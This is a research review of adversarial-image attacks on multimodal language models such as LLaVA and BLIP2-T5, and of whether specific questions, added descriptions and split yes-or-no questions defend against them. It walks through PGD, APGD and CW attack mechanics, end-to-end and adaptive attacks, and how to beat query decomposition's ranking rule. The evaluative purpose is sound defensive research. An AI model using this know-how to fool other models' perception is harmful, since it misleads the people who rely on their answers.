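# Richer prompts, step-by-step reasoning and split questions as defences against adversarial images

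## What is an image-only attack, and what can a defender change in the text?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer about it. Much of the early research on these images concerned classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Multimodal models, which are language models that also take images, have the same weakness, but unlike classifiers they also take a prompt, the text containing the user's question and any accompanying instructions. An image-only attack alters the picture and leaves the prompt untouched, so the defender can still change the prompt. Since 2023, several research groups have reported that richer prompts, or a request to reason before answering, reduce the damage. Whether that protection lasts depends on how the model combines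 the image and the prompt, and on what the attacker planned for when altering the picture.

### From pixels and words to an answer

Most multimodal models have three parts. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA, an open model with a simple version of each. Its image encoder is the vision half of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. A connecting layer multiplies each feature vector by a trained matrix to make it the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model takes the converted patches and the words of the prompt as one sequence. It writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the image, the prompt and the tokens already written.

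This layout became the common one. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) traces it from LLaVA to the InternVL and Qwen-VL series. Qwen3-VL keeps the same three modules, and its connecting layer compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). In its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors enter the language model's context just as word vectors do, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Some older models in the experiments, such as BLIP-2, instead connect the parts through a "Q-former", a small network whose trained query vectors gather information from the image features.

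In the LLaVA layout, the encoder processes the picture without using the question, so a better prompt cannot repair features that the attacker has damaged. It can only change what the language model does with them: which patches it draws on, how heavily it weighs the picture against the text, and how much it writes before answering. There is some room for this, since Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *VEAttack* that when a model answered questions about pictures, its output tokens gave the instruction an average attention of 0.47 and the image 0.08.

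A few recent models have no separate encoder. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, note that most modern models still use a pretrained encoder, while encoder-free models pass lightly processed image patches straight to the language model. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, list Gemma 4 12B as a production-scale encoder-free model. An attack computed on the encoder alone has no ready target in such models. But according to Chen and colleagues, the early layers of the language model take over the encoder's work. An attacker might target those layers instead.

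### The attacker's problem

Write f(x, p) for the model's output on image x and prompt p, y for the right answer, and δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds to the pixels. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ, p), y), subject to |δ| ≤ ε.

L is the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. It is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel value can change. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8.

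Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, but a simple search does well. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard method. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. One step of PGD moves every value by a fixed amount α in that direction and then projects the result, which means pulling back any value that has left the budget:

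new x = project(x + α · sign(gradient of L)).

In a simple example, three pixel values start at 100, 180 and 254, the step size α is 2 levels, and the limit on total change ε is 8 levels. The model gives the right answer a probability of 70%, a loss of 0.36, and the gradients are +0.03, −0.02 and +0.01 per level. PGD uses only their signs. The first value rises to 102, the second falls to 178, and the third rises only to 255, the maximum for a pixel. The loss grows by roughly 2 × 0.03 + 2 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.11, to 0.47, and the probability of the right answer drops to about 63%. The attacker then computes a new gradient and repeats. If the first value keeps rising, it reaches 108 after four steps; a fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 such values, so changes too small to notice can add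 up to a wrong answer.

If the step size α is badly chosen, the search stalls and the model looks more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced APGD, a variant that sets the step automatically. The step starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, APGD halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best image found so far. Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with two other attacks and re-tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but one case they measured a lower robust accuracy (the share of right answers on attacked images) than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it fell by more than 10%. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, and a stronger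 attack within the same budget may lower it.

A third method in the experiments, the Carlini–Wagner or CW attack, turns the problem round: it seeks the smallest perturbation that produces an error.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can reach

An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular output T (a targeted attack), in which case they minimise L(f(x + δ, p), T). Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so people who propose a defence normally test it against untargeted ones. A model that withstands every untargeted attack also withstands the targeted ones.

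An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and collect outputs, or cannot query the model at all. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) assumed black-box access and did not let the attacker change the text. They prepared images on a surrogate, a public encoder such as CLIP, and relied on the effect transferring to the victim model. They then improved the images by sending the victim many randomly perturbed copies and estimating a gradient from the differences in its replies.

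Attackers also choose how much of the model to use. An end-to-end attack computes the perturbation through the whole model, using a particular prompt and the model's output. An encoder-only attack uses only the image encoder. Mei and colleagues' encoder-only attack made the patch features of the altered image differ in direction as much as possible from those of the original, which required no prompt or correct answer. With a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 100 steps, their attack on a captioning dataset took 8.5 hours, compared with 25.5 hours for end-to-end APGD. They also proved that if the connecting layer is linear and its smallest singular value σ is above zero, a change of size Δ in the features produces a change of at least σΔ in what the language model receives. Under these conditions, the change cannot disappear before it reaches the language model, but this does not guarantee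 that the answer changes.

An encoder-only attack can focus on the main object in a picture without using the user's question. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) did this in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* by comparing the encoded picture with encoded labels of the form "a photo of a sheep" and using PGD to push the picture's encoding away from that of the correct label.

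### One prompt for the attack, another for the answer

The prompt p in the attacker's formula is the one the attacker used to make the image. The model may answer a different prompt, q, because the user asks something else or a developer adds instructions around the question. The relevant loss is then L(f(x + δₚ, q), y), where δₚ is the perturbation made with p, and the attacker did not maximise this loss.

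Suppose an attack is optimised against prompt p, and the model answers 20% of the attacked images correctly under p and 50% under q. Prompt q may make the model more robust, so that it answers more images correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Or the perturbation may be fitted to p and would be weaker under any other wording. To tell which explanation is right, an experimenter reruns the attack against q. If accuracy under q then falls to about 20%, the earlier gain came from the mismatch between prompts. If it stays near 50%, q itself protects the model.

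Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) found in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* that an image made with a single prompt had "highly limited" power to mislead a model under other prompts, although attackers can also optimise one image over many prompts. Mei and colleagues saw a similar effect between tasks, where end-to-end images made for captioning did little harm to question answering, and vice versa.

For encoder-only attacks, p drops out of the formula, so a gain under q cannot strictly come from a mismatch of prompts. A looser mismatch remains. The model may still answer correctly about the weather in a picture that Cui and colleagues altered to move it away from "sheep", because the attacker never targeted the weather. The attacker also hasn't used the language model, through which q has its effect.

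### Changes to the text

Five kinds of change recur in the research. Take a street photograph and the plain question "What is in this picture?"

- A more specific question names the thing it is about: "What colour is the bicycle by the wall?"
- Added context is a statement about the scene, the object or the task, such as "A bicycle has two wheels, a frame and handlebars."
- Rewording keeps the request and alters its phrasing or length, or adds a warning that someone may have tampered with the picture.
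- Step-by-step reasoning, or chain-of-thought, has the model write out intermediate steps (the rationale) before the answer.
- Split questions, or query decomposition, replace one question with several narrower ones ("Is there a bicycle?", "Is there a dog?") and combine the answers by a rule.

None of these defences requires retraining the model, which explains much of their appeal. They differ in what an attacker who knows about them has to do. If the defender uses a fixed wording, the attacker just replaces p with q. If the defender splits the question, a single perturbation has to spoil enough of the answers to change the combined result. If the model reasons step by step, it produces intermediate text that changes with the image, and the attacker has to decide whether to target the reasoning, the answer or both.

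### Why the attacker should know the defence

An unadapted attack is one prepared without regard to the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has fully specified the defence, using knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. The threat model is the set of stated assumptions about what the attacker knows and may change. Athalye and colleagues call for adaptive attacks because one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, whereas the defender has to show that no permitted attack succeeds, including attacks that nobody has yet devised.

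Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had accepted in 2018. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially. One of the defences randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and had dismissed a fuller attack over the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws and reduced the accuracy to 0.0%, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. If a defender picks a prompt's wording at random from a pool, an attacker can try the same averaging over the possible wordings.

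By 2020, nearly every new defence came with some adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all thirteen defences they selected, although the designers of almost all of them had tried adaptive attacks. Many evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without refitting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since each defence needs an attack designed around it. A paper's report that its defence survived an adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence unless the reader knows what the attacker optimised.

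Both studies dealt with classifiers, so applying their lesson to prompts is an inference, not a measured result. The inference seems strong for a developer's fixed template, which is part of the defence and which an attacker may well discover or guess. It is weaker for the user's own question, because someone who posts an altered picture online usually cannot know what a stranger will ask about it. A test with pictures that weren't adapted to the prompt is informative about that attacker, but its results apply only to pictures made by people who did not anticipate the prompt.

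### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of right answers on unaltered images. The damage from an attack is the drop from clean to robust accuracy, expressed either in percentage points (absolute) or as a share of clean accuracy (relative). Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, so it depends on how the experimenter defines success. Luo and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful only if the output matches the target text exactly, but an untargeted one if the output differs at all from the output on the clean image. A change from "bicycle" to "bike" would therefore count as a success, so the untargeted rate is not simply 100% minus robust accuracy.

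Two prompts can rank in opposite orders depending on whether drops are measured in absolute or relative terms. Cui and colleagues asked LLaVA to identify objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, before and after an encoder-only PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

| Prompt | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 28.10% | 10.34% | 17.76 points | 63% |
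| Split questions with context | 90.62% | 58.52% | 32.10 points | 35% |

The plain question loses fewer percentage points of accuracy under attack, but the split questions lose a smaller share of their original accuracy. The absolute drop can make a weak prompt look robust, since a model that is right 28% of the time cannot lose more than 28 points. The relative drop corrects for this but doesn't show the final accuracy, which matters more to anyone relying on the answers. Under attack, the model was right 58.52% of the time with the split questions and 10.34% with the plain one. This gap doesn't reflect robustness alone, because the split version was also far more accurate on clean pictures and offered the model 20 candidate objects, always including the right one, while the plain question offered none.

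## Does a more specific question, or a description of the object, protect the answer?

Much of the case for richer prompts rests on a study by Cui and colleagues, which appeared in December 2023 and at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024. They argued that a multimodal model resists an attacked image when the question is about something other than the attacked object, and that describing the object in the prompt restores much of the lost accuracy. Newer models have since replaced the three they tested. More seriously, much of the protection they measured seems to come from text that lets a model answer without relying on the picture.

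### Captions collapse while answers hold up

The three models were LLaVA-1.5, BLIP2-T5 and InstructBLIP. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP both use the language model Vicuna-13B, while BLIP2-T5 uses Flan-T5-XXL. BLIP2-T5 and InstructBLIP process images with the EVA-CLIP encoder and a Q-former, whereas LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP and a connecting layer.

Cui and colleagues ran PGD, APGD and CW attacks at two strengths, targeting only the image encoder. The normal PGD and APGD attacks took 20 steps within a budget of 8/255 and made changes people can hardly see. The strong versions took 40 steps within a budget of 0.2, or 51/255, and left obvious noise. CW has no fixed budget, so for its strong version Cui and colleagues raised the weight on causing an error from 20 to 100, and the perturbations stayed invisible.

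The attacker in these experiments never saw the questions. For VQA V2, a large set of questions about everyday photographs, the attack targeted the label of the picture's main object. Four other question-answering datasets had no such labels, so LLaVA wrote a one-sentence caption for each picture, and the attack targeted that caption.

The models did very badly when they had to describe the attacked pictures. Cui and colleagues asked each model for a short caption and compared it with every caption in the test set. The model scored a point if the closest match was one of the five captions people had written for that picture. Under normal PGD, InstructBLIP's score fell from 37.82% to 1.9%, BLIP2-T5's from 32.34% to 1.4% and LLaVA's from 36.58% to 13.1%.

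Normal PGD hurt question answering much less than captioning, where LLaVA lost 64% of its clean score. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with pictures, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 71.59% to 68.77%, a relative loss of 4%. On VQA V2 it fell from 78.43% to 64.38%, a relative loss of 18%. On TextVQA, whose questions are about writing in the picture, it fell from 62.14% to 51.44%. InstructBLIP did somewhat worse, dropping from 45.08% to 40.66% on ScienceQA and from 76.07% to 56.33% on VQA V2.

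Cui and colleagues contrast a drop of 8.10% for the multimodal models on ScienceQA with a drop of 99.73% for their encoders. It would not be fair to conclude from these numbers alone that the language model repairs nearly all the damage.

The encoder had to pick the right caption out of a large collection, while ScienceQA offers only a few options per question. An encoder can also fail without losing much information. The CW attack stopped as soon as any wrong label scored above the right one, because Cui and colleagues set the required margin to zero. When the task was to name the main object in photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, strong CW cut CLIP's accuracy from 89.21% to 0.04%. LLaVA still named the object in 77.10% of the same pictures, against 87.51% of the clean ones. The attack had probably moved the features just far enough to change CLIP's ranking, leaving enough information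 for the language model to name most of the objects.

### Does the question miss what the attacker targeted?

Cui and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between captions and answers. The attack may damage only what the label or caption mentions, leaving questions about anything else unaffected. The text around a question, such as the background information in ScienceQA, may also help the model to answer.

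Cui and colleagues sorted the VQA V2 questions by their opening words to support the idea of a missed target. Under normal APGD, LLaVA lost the most accuracy on questions such as "What animal", "What room" and "What color", and far less on questions beginning with "Is", "Has" or "Can". BLIP2-T5 and InstructBLIP showed the same pattern under normal PGD. Cui and colleagues think the "what" questions are about the main object and its attributes, while the others are about the periphery of the picture.

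Some of their examples fit this account. After a strong APGD attack on a photograph of a white cockatoo, LLaVA described "a painting of a forest with strange creatures" and identified the animal as human. When asked how one could tell the location was tropical, it correctly mentioned palm trees. But it also gave the right colour for the bird, which was the object under attack.

The breakdown by question type has another possible cause. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), which introduced the VQA V2 dataset, reports results for a network trained on the questions and answers without any pictures. It answered 67.01% of yes-or-no questions correctly, 31.55% of those that asked for a number and 27.37% of the rest. A program that always answers "yes" gets 61.20% of the yes-or-no questions right. If an attack wiped out everything in the picture, accuracy could still stay near two thirds on "Is"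 questions while falling to about a quarter on "What" questions, so the chart would look much the same whether or not the attack had missed its target.

A fairer test would use only yes-or-no questions, and compare those about the attacked object with those about the background of the same picture. Cui and colleagues did not make this comparison, but they did test the models on POPE, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, where guessing scores about 50%. LLaVA's score fell from 85.55% to 73.13% under normal PGD. Under strong PGD and APGD, the three models scored between 52% and 65%, so the yes-or-no form gives little protection beyond the chance of guessing correctly.

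Any protection gained by asking about something the attack did not target also depends on what the attacker chose to target. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) describes VT-Attack, which corrupts the encoder's visual tokens without singling out one object. With such a picture in the prompt, LLaVA failed to give a reasonable reply even to "What is artificial intelligence?", a question unrelated to the picture. The paper gives only one example of this, which shows that such a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

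The language model may also suppress some of the damage. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) examines pictures whose internal representation was corrupted by an attack, but whose description by the model barely changed. The study used a "logit lens", which converts the activity in each layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. The language model amplified the corrupted signal from layer to layer for susceptible pictures and suppressed it for resistant ones. This could explain why some answers survive an attack regardless of what the user asks, but it provides no rule for writing a better prompt.

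Asking about something the attack did not target is of little use as a defence, because someone who needs to know which animal is in a photograph gains nothing from a correct answer about the trees.

### How much can a model answer without the picture?

In the most revealing examples, a model's answer contradicts its own description. InstructBLIP described the attacked cockatoo as "an orange spiral pattern on a white background", yet it too answered "palm trees" to the question about the tropical location. BLIP2-T5 described an attacked photograph of two giraffes as "an abstract image of a circular pattern". It said there were two when asked how many giraffes there were, but said "octopus" when asked what the animals were. Cui and colleagues count the palm trees and the two giraffes as correct answers, but the questions already contained the words "tropical" and "giraffes".

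Cui and colleagues acknowledge that LLaVA may sometimes be guessing from the question, and that ScienceQA questions can often be answered from the text alone. They did not measure how often this happens, which would require asking the same questions without the pictures.

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports that measurement for ScienceQA, using the same version of LLaVA. The model scored 72.2% with the pictures and 66.5% without them. Its language model alone, before any training on pictures, scored 59.5%. The study also tested eight language models without the pictures, and at least six of them gave the correct answer on 57.2% of the questions.

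For VQA V2, the rough equivalent is the network trained on questions alone, which scored 44.26% overall. The table lists these text-only scores beside LLaVA's results under attack.

| Dataset | Clean | Normal PGD | Strong PGD | Strong APGD | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 71.59% | 68.77% | 64.75% | 68.22% | 66.5% |
| VQA V2 | 78.43% | 64.38% | 51.22% | 44.60% | 44.26% |

The text-only score changes the meaning of a small drop. An attack that merely destroys visual information can remove only what the picture contributed, which is the difference between clean accuracy and text-only accuracy. The share of that contribution lost is

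(clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / (clean accuracy − text-only accuracy).

For ScienceQA under normal PGD, this ratio is 2.82 / 5.09, or about 55%. For VQA V2 it is 14.05 / 34.17, or about 41%. By this measure, LLaVA was no more robust on ScienceQA than on VQA V2, and it lost fewer points on ScienceQA because it had fewer to lose. Strong PGD lowered LLaVA's ScienceQA score to slightly below its text-only level, and strong APGD lowered its VQA V2 score almost exactly to the text-only level.

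These percentages are approximate. The ScienceQA scores come from two different test set-ups, although their results with clean pictures differ by less than a point. The text-only network for VQA V2 dates from 2016 and had learned the dataset's common answers, so LLaVA without pictures might score higher or lower. Still, LLaVA's 64.38% under normal PGD is well above any plausible score from guessing on the question alone, so some visual information survived this weaker attack.

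The results for BLIP2-T5 are similar. *MM-BigBench* (2023) found that BLIP2-T5's language model, given only the text, came within 6.7% of BLIP2 with pictures on ScienceQA. Normal PGD lowered BLIP2-T5's score from 74.71% to 69.71%, a relative drop of about 6.7%.

Recent models still answer many visual questions without seeing anything. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) put 4,751 questions without their pictures to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models gave 11,102 correct answers in 31,248 attempts with pictures, and 6,570 in the same number without. In 9.2% of the attempts without pictures, the models stated that necessary visual evidence was missing. A user therefore cannot count on a model to mention that it is guessing.

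A detailed question can make guessing easier. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), one question asks what physical process created the muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, and what visible evidence supports that conclusion. Without the picture, GPT-6 Astra correctly proposed a flash flood or mudflow and cited exposed roots and uprooted trees that it could not have seen. If an attack had ruined the picture, the same answer would have counted as evidence that the specific question made the model robust.

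Such cases are rare in that benchmark, so it is a better test of the claim. GPT-6 Astra passed only 4 of its 522 tasks on all three attempts without the pictures or other media. The questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) are also hard to guess. Removing the picture lowers models' scores by between 34 and 61 percentage points on the easiest version of the questions. No published study appears to have repeated Cui and colleagues' comparison on either benchmark. Studies still use VQA V2 for this purpose, including *PDA* (2026), which proposes a defence that paraphrases a question and splits it into parts.

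### Attacks that take the question into account

If an attack only destroys visual information, the model's score should fall no lower than its text-only score. An end-to-end attack, which uses the question and the correct answer, can lower the score further by pushing the model away from an answer it would otherwise have guessed.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, ran end-to-end attacks on the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. On 500 pictures from VQA V2, 100 steps of APGD lowered its accuracy from 75.46% to 28.40% with a budget of 4/255, and to 26.34% with 8/255. The 8/255 attack lowered accuracy by 49 points, whereas Cui and colleagues' encoder-only APGD, with the same budget, lowered the larger version's accuracy by 11 points, to 67.41%.

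Malik and colleagues then strengthened the attack. They ran APGD against several of the accepted answers to each question, set aside the pictures that had already failed, and attacked the rest again with more precise arithmetic. Accuracy fell to 0% on VQA V2, TextVQA and two other question-answering datasets.

The two studies differ in model size and number of steps, so the end-to-end attack does not explain the whole gap. But even the single APGD run left LLaVA about 18 points below the network that had never been given a picture. A specific question did not protect the model from an attacker who knew the question.

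An end-to-end attack can also be too weak to reveal much. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) used PGD on 500 VQA V2 questions to compare LLaVA-1.5-13B with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. With a budget of 255/255, LLaVA's accuracy fell by 36.0 percentage points, while Llama's never fell by more than 10.4 points from a clean accuracy of 42.8%. That budget lets the attacker replace the picture with any other, so an effective attack should have reduced accuracy far more. The scoring was also lenient because it accepted any answer contained in an annotator's answer, so "no" would count as correct where an annotator had written "snow". Llama's small losses are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

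### A description of the correct object

Cui and colleagues tested added context more directly on COCO photographs. They asked LLaVA to write a general one-sentence description of each class of object. They then asked the three models to name the main object in each picture, adding the description of the correct class to the prompt and keeping everything else the same.

Adding a description of the object to the prompt raised LLaVA's accuracy from 48.25% to 73.62% under normal PGD and from 22.58% to 57.06% under strong PGD.

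| Model and prompt | Clean | Normal APGD | Strong APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, plain question | 87.51% | 52.06% | 8.11% |
| LLaVA, with description | 93.74% | 72.61% | 37.65% |
| BLIP2-T5, plain question | 86.47% | 31.39% | 2.37% |
| BLIP2-T5, with description | 97.67% | 87.29% | 98.43% |
| InstructBLIP, plain question | 89.89% | 22.35% | 2.18% |
| InstructBLIP, with description | 88.94% | 68.74% | 89.22% |

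With the description in the prompt, BLIP2-T5 was more accurate on the most heavily attacked pictures (98.43%) than on clean ones (97.67%). Its accuracy rose by 11 points between the normal and the strong attack, and InstructBLIP showed the same pattern. If the description helped the models interpret damaged visual features, accuracy should fall as the damage grows.

The likely explanation is that the description gives away the answer. The researchers chose it because it matched the correct object, so a model can name the object from the text and ignore the picture. Cui and colleagues suspect that BLIP2-T5 and InstructBLIP did this under strong APGD. The normal attack may have done more harm because the picture still resembled some other object, which conflicted with the description. After the strong attack, BLIP2-T5 interpreted the picture as an abstract pattern, which did not contradict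 the text.

LLaVA's accuracy did fall as the attack grew stronger, from 72.61% to 37.65%. Cui and colleagues suggest that the models differ because LLaVA keeps visual tokens separate from the text, while a Q-former blends the two and may let the text outweigh the picture. LLaVA evidently gave the picture more weight, but its gain did not necessarily come from using the picture better. A model that copied the answer from the description in some cases and relied on the corrupted picture in others would produce the same figures.

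Several controls could separate these possibilities. The model's accuracy with the description but no picture would show how much the text gives away. A description of the wrong object would show whether the model copies the text, for example by answering "bicycle" when the picture shows a sheep and the text describes a bicycle. A true sentence that does not identify the object, such as "This is an outdoor photograph", would show whether context helps in any other way. Cui and colleagues ran none of these controls. They also did not rerun the attack with the description in the prompt. That would require an end-to-end attack, because the encoder never receives the text.

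In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran close equivalents of the first three controls on clean pictures. For each of 1,000 questions from VQA V2, they used GPT-4o to write one description that supported the correct answer and one that supported a wrong answer. When the question was which green vegetable was on a pizza, the first description mentioned slices of green pepper and the second mentioned broccoli. The researchers used Wikipedia passages as irrelevant text, and they warned the models in the prompt that the text might contain errors.

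LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, answered 79.45% of the questions correctly with no added text. A matching description, which contained the answer, raised this to 92.32%. Irrelevant text left it at 79.43%, so extra text alone did not help. A description containing a wrong answer lowered accuracy to 28.69%, although the picture was intact and the prompt had warned the model.

GPT-4o answered 90.07% of the questions correctly with only the matching text, compared with 78.39% with only the picture. A description this good would produce a high score on any attacked image, including a blank one.

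Wrong text affected some models much less. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.39% to 70.75%, while Claude Sonnet's rose from 66.88% to 68.17%. Among the open models, size helped somewhat. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT scored 42.87% with wrong text, against 28.69% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Telling the smaller model to focus on the picture raised its score only to 34.27%. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples with matching, wrong, irrelevant and no added text, its accuracy with wrong text reached 71.25%, but its accuracy with matching text fell from 92.32% to 87.56%.

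Deng and colleagues did not attack the pictures, and no published study appears to have run these controls on attacked ones. They did find that a model tended to follow the text when, by their estimates, it was certain from the text alone and uncertain from the picture alone. If this also holds for attacked pictures, an attack that makes a picture hard to interpret should make the model more likely to follow any description, right or wrong. An attack that makes the model confident of a wrong object might have the opposite effect, which would fit BLIP2-T5's lower score under the normal attack.

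Added context can still help. A shop that asks a model to check a product photograph already knows what the product should be, and an attacker cannot remove a correct description by altering pixels. But the description has to come from a source the attacker does not control. Deng and colleagues tested this by having models identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML code. When the researchers inserted an invented brand name into the code, the accuracy of one open model, Molmo-7B-D, fell from 87.44% to 41.44%, while GPT-4o's remained at about 89%.

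Context might also help with questions it does not directly answer. For example, knowing that a picture contains sheep could help a model count them. Cui and colleagues show one attacked photograph of two sheep for which LLaVA answered correctly after receiving more context, but they measured the effect only on naming the object, where the description reveals the answer. They also acknowledge that a defender rarely knows the correct object in advance, so they propose asking about every candidate object in turn, each with its own description.

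## Does splitting one question into many yes-or-no questions help?

LLaVA identified far more attacked pictures correctly when Cui and colleagues asked it about each candidate object in turn, a method they call query decomposition. But much of the gain may come from having a short list of candidates, and no published study appears to have tested the method against an attack designed around its decision rule. The closest test, from September 2026, suggests that such an attack would often work on newer models.

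### From one question to twenty

Query decomposition has four steps:

1. Draw up a list of candidate classes. For each picture, Cui and colleagues chose 20 at random and made sure the right one was among them.
2. For each class, ask whether that object is present, and include a description of the object in the prompt.
3. Read the model's confidence from its final layer, which gives every possible next token a score.
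4. Choose the class with the highest confidence.

The third step is needed because "yes" can be the correct answer to several questions, since a street photograph may contain a bicycle, a car and a person. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) distinguishes four ways of reading a model's answer in tests of this kind. One is to search the written reply for "yes" or "no", which would leave all three objects tied. Cui and colleagues do not specify which tokens they counted towards the confidence.

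They tested LLaVA on the same encoder-only attacks as in their other experiments. In the table, "plain" is the single open question, and "split" is query decomposition with descriptions.

| Dataset and prompt | Clean | Normal PGD | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Strong PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, plain | 87.51% | 48.25% | 39.26 points | 45% | 22.58% |
| COCO, split | 98.42% | 65.30% | 33.12 points | 34% | 35.88% |
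| ImageNet, plain | 28.10% | 10.34% | 17.76 points | 63% | 3.44% |
| ImageNet, split | 90.62% | 58.52% | 32.10 points | 35% | 29.96% |

Splitting raised ImageNet accuracy by 62.52 points on clean pictures and by 48.18 on attacked ones, so most of the improvement has nothing to do with attacks. The split version loses a smaller share of its accuracy to attacks on ImageNet, but it loses more points. On COCO, splitting added 10.91 points on clean pictures and 17.05 on attacked ones, and the split version loses less to attacks in both absolute and relative terms.

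### The list, the descriptions and the splitting

The plain question did not list the 20 candidates. LLaVA answered it in a word or phrase, and Cui and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder to match that answer to the closest class label, apparently from the full set. The two versions therefore differ in the candidate list, the descriptions and the yes-or-no form.

The list alone could explain a great deal, because 20 random candidates leave out most of the similar classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, so the answer "dog" doesn't identify the breed. The same problem appears in Cui and colleagues' tests on other finely divided datasets. On clean pictures of dishes from Food-101, CLIP chose the right label 90.18% of the time, but LLaVA's short answers matched it only 31.80% of the time.

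A short list also removes many of the wrong answers that an attack might produce. Suppose a perturbation makes a terrier look like one particular wrong class. If the other 19 candidates are drawn at random from the remaining 999 classes, that wrong class has a 1.9% chance of being on the list. With COCO's 80 classes, the chance is 24%. If the wrong class is not on the list, the model cannot choose it, however badly the attack has damaged the features. Random guessing matters much less, since it scores only 5% with 20 candidates.

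A harder list of candidates would include plausible wrong answers. One version of POPE, the benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects, asks about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, such as skis in a snowboarding scene. Cui and colleagues did not test query decomposition with such candidates.

The descriptions probably matter less here than in the experiment where the prompt described only the correct object and so gave away the answer. Query decomposition describes every candidate, so the text no longer singles out the right one. Consistent with this, LLaVA did worse under attack with query decomposition, even though it also had the short list. It scored 65.30% on COCO under normal PGD, compared with 73.62% when it had only the correct description, and the gap was wider under strong PGD.

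No experiment isolates the effect of splitting the question. Matching LLaVA's open answers to the same 20 labels would show how much the list of labels contributes. A single multiple-choice question naming all 20 would be a fair baseline for 20 separate questions without descriptions, and adding the descriptions would show whether they help. Another test could have CLIP choose among the 20 labels on its own. If it did as well as LLaVA, the yes-or-no questions would be unnecessary.

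### Changing the ranking

An attacker only needs one wrong class to score higher than the right one, so splitting the question doesn't force them to spoil many answers. In this invented example, the picture shows a sheep and there are three candidate classes. The numbers are the model's confidence in "yes".

| Picture | Sheep | Goat | Dog | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Sheep |
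| Attack that only pushes away from "sheep" | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Sheep |
| Attack that also pushes towards "goat" | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.12 | Goat |

The attack in the second row lowers the sheep's score more than the attack in the last row does, yet the sheep still wins. Under the last attack, the model is still fairly confident that there is a sheep and correctly rejects the dog, but its final choice is wrong because a wrong answer leads by 0.04.

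Write s_c(x + δ) for the confidence in "yes" when the question is about class c. Let y be the right class and w a wrong one on the list. An attacker who knows the defence would solve

maximise s_w(x + δ) − s_y(x + δ), subject to |δ| ≤ ε.

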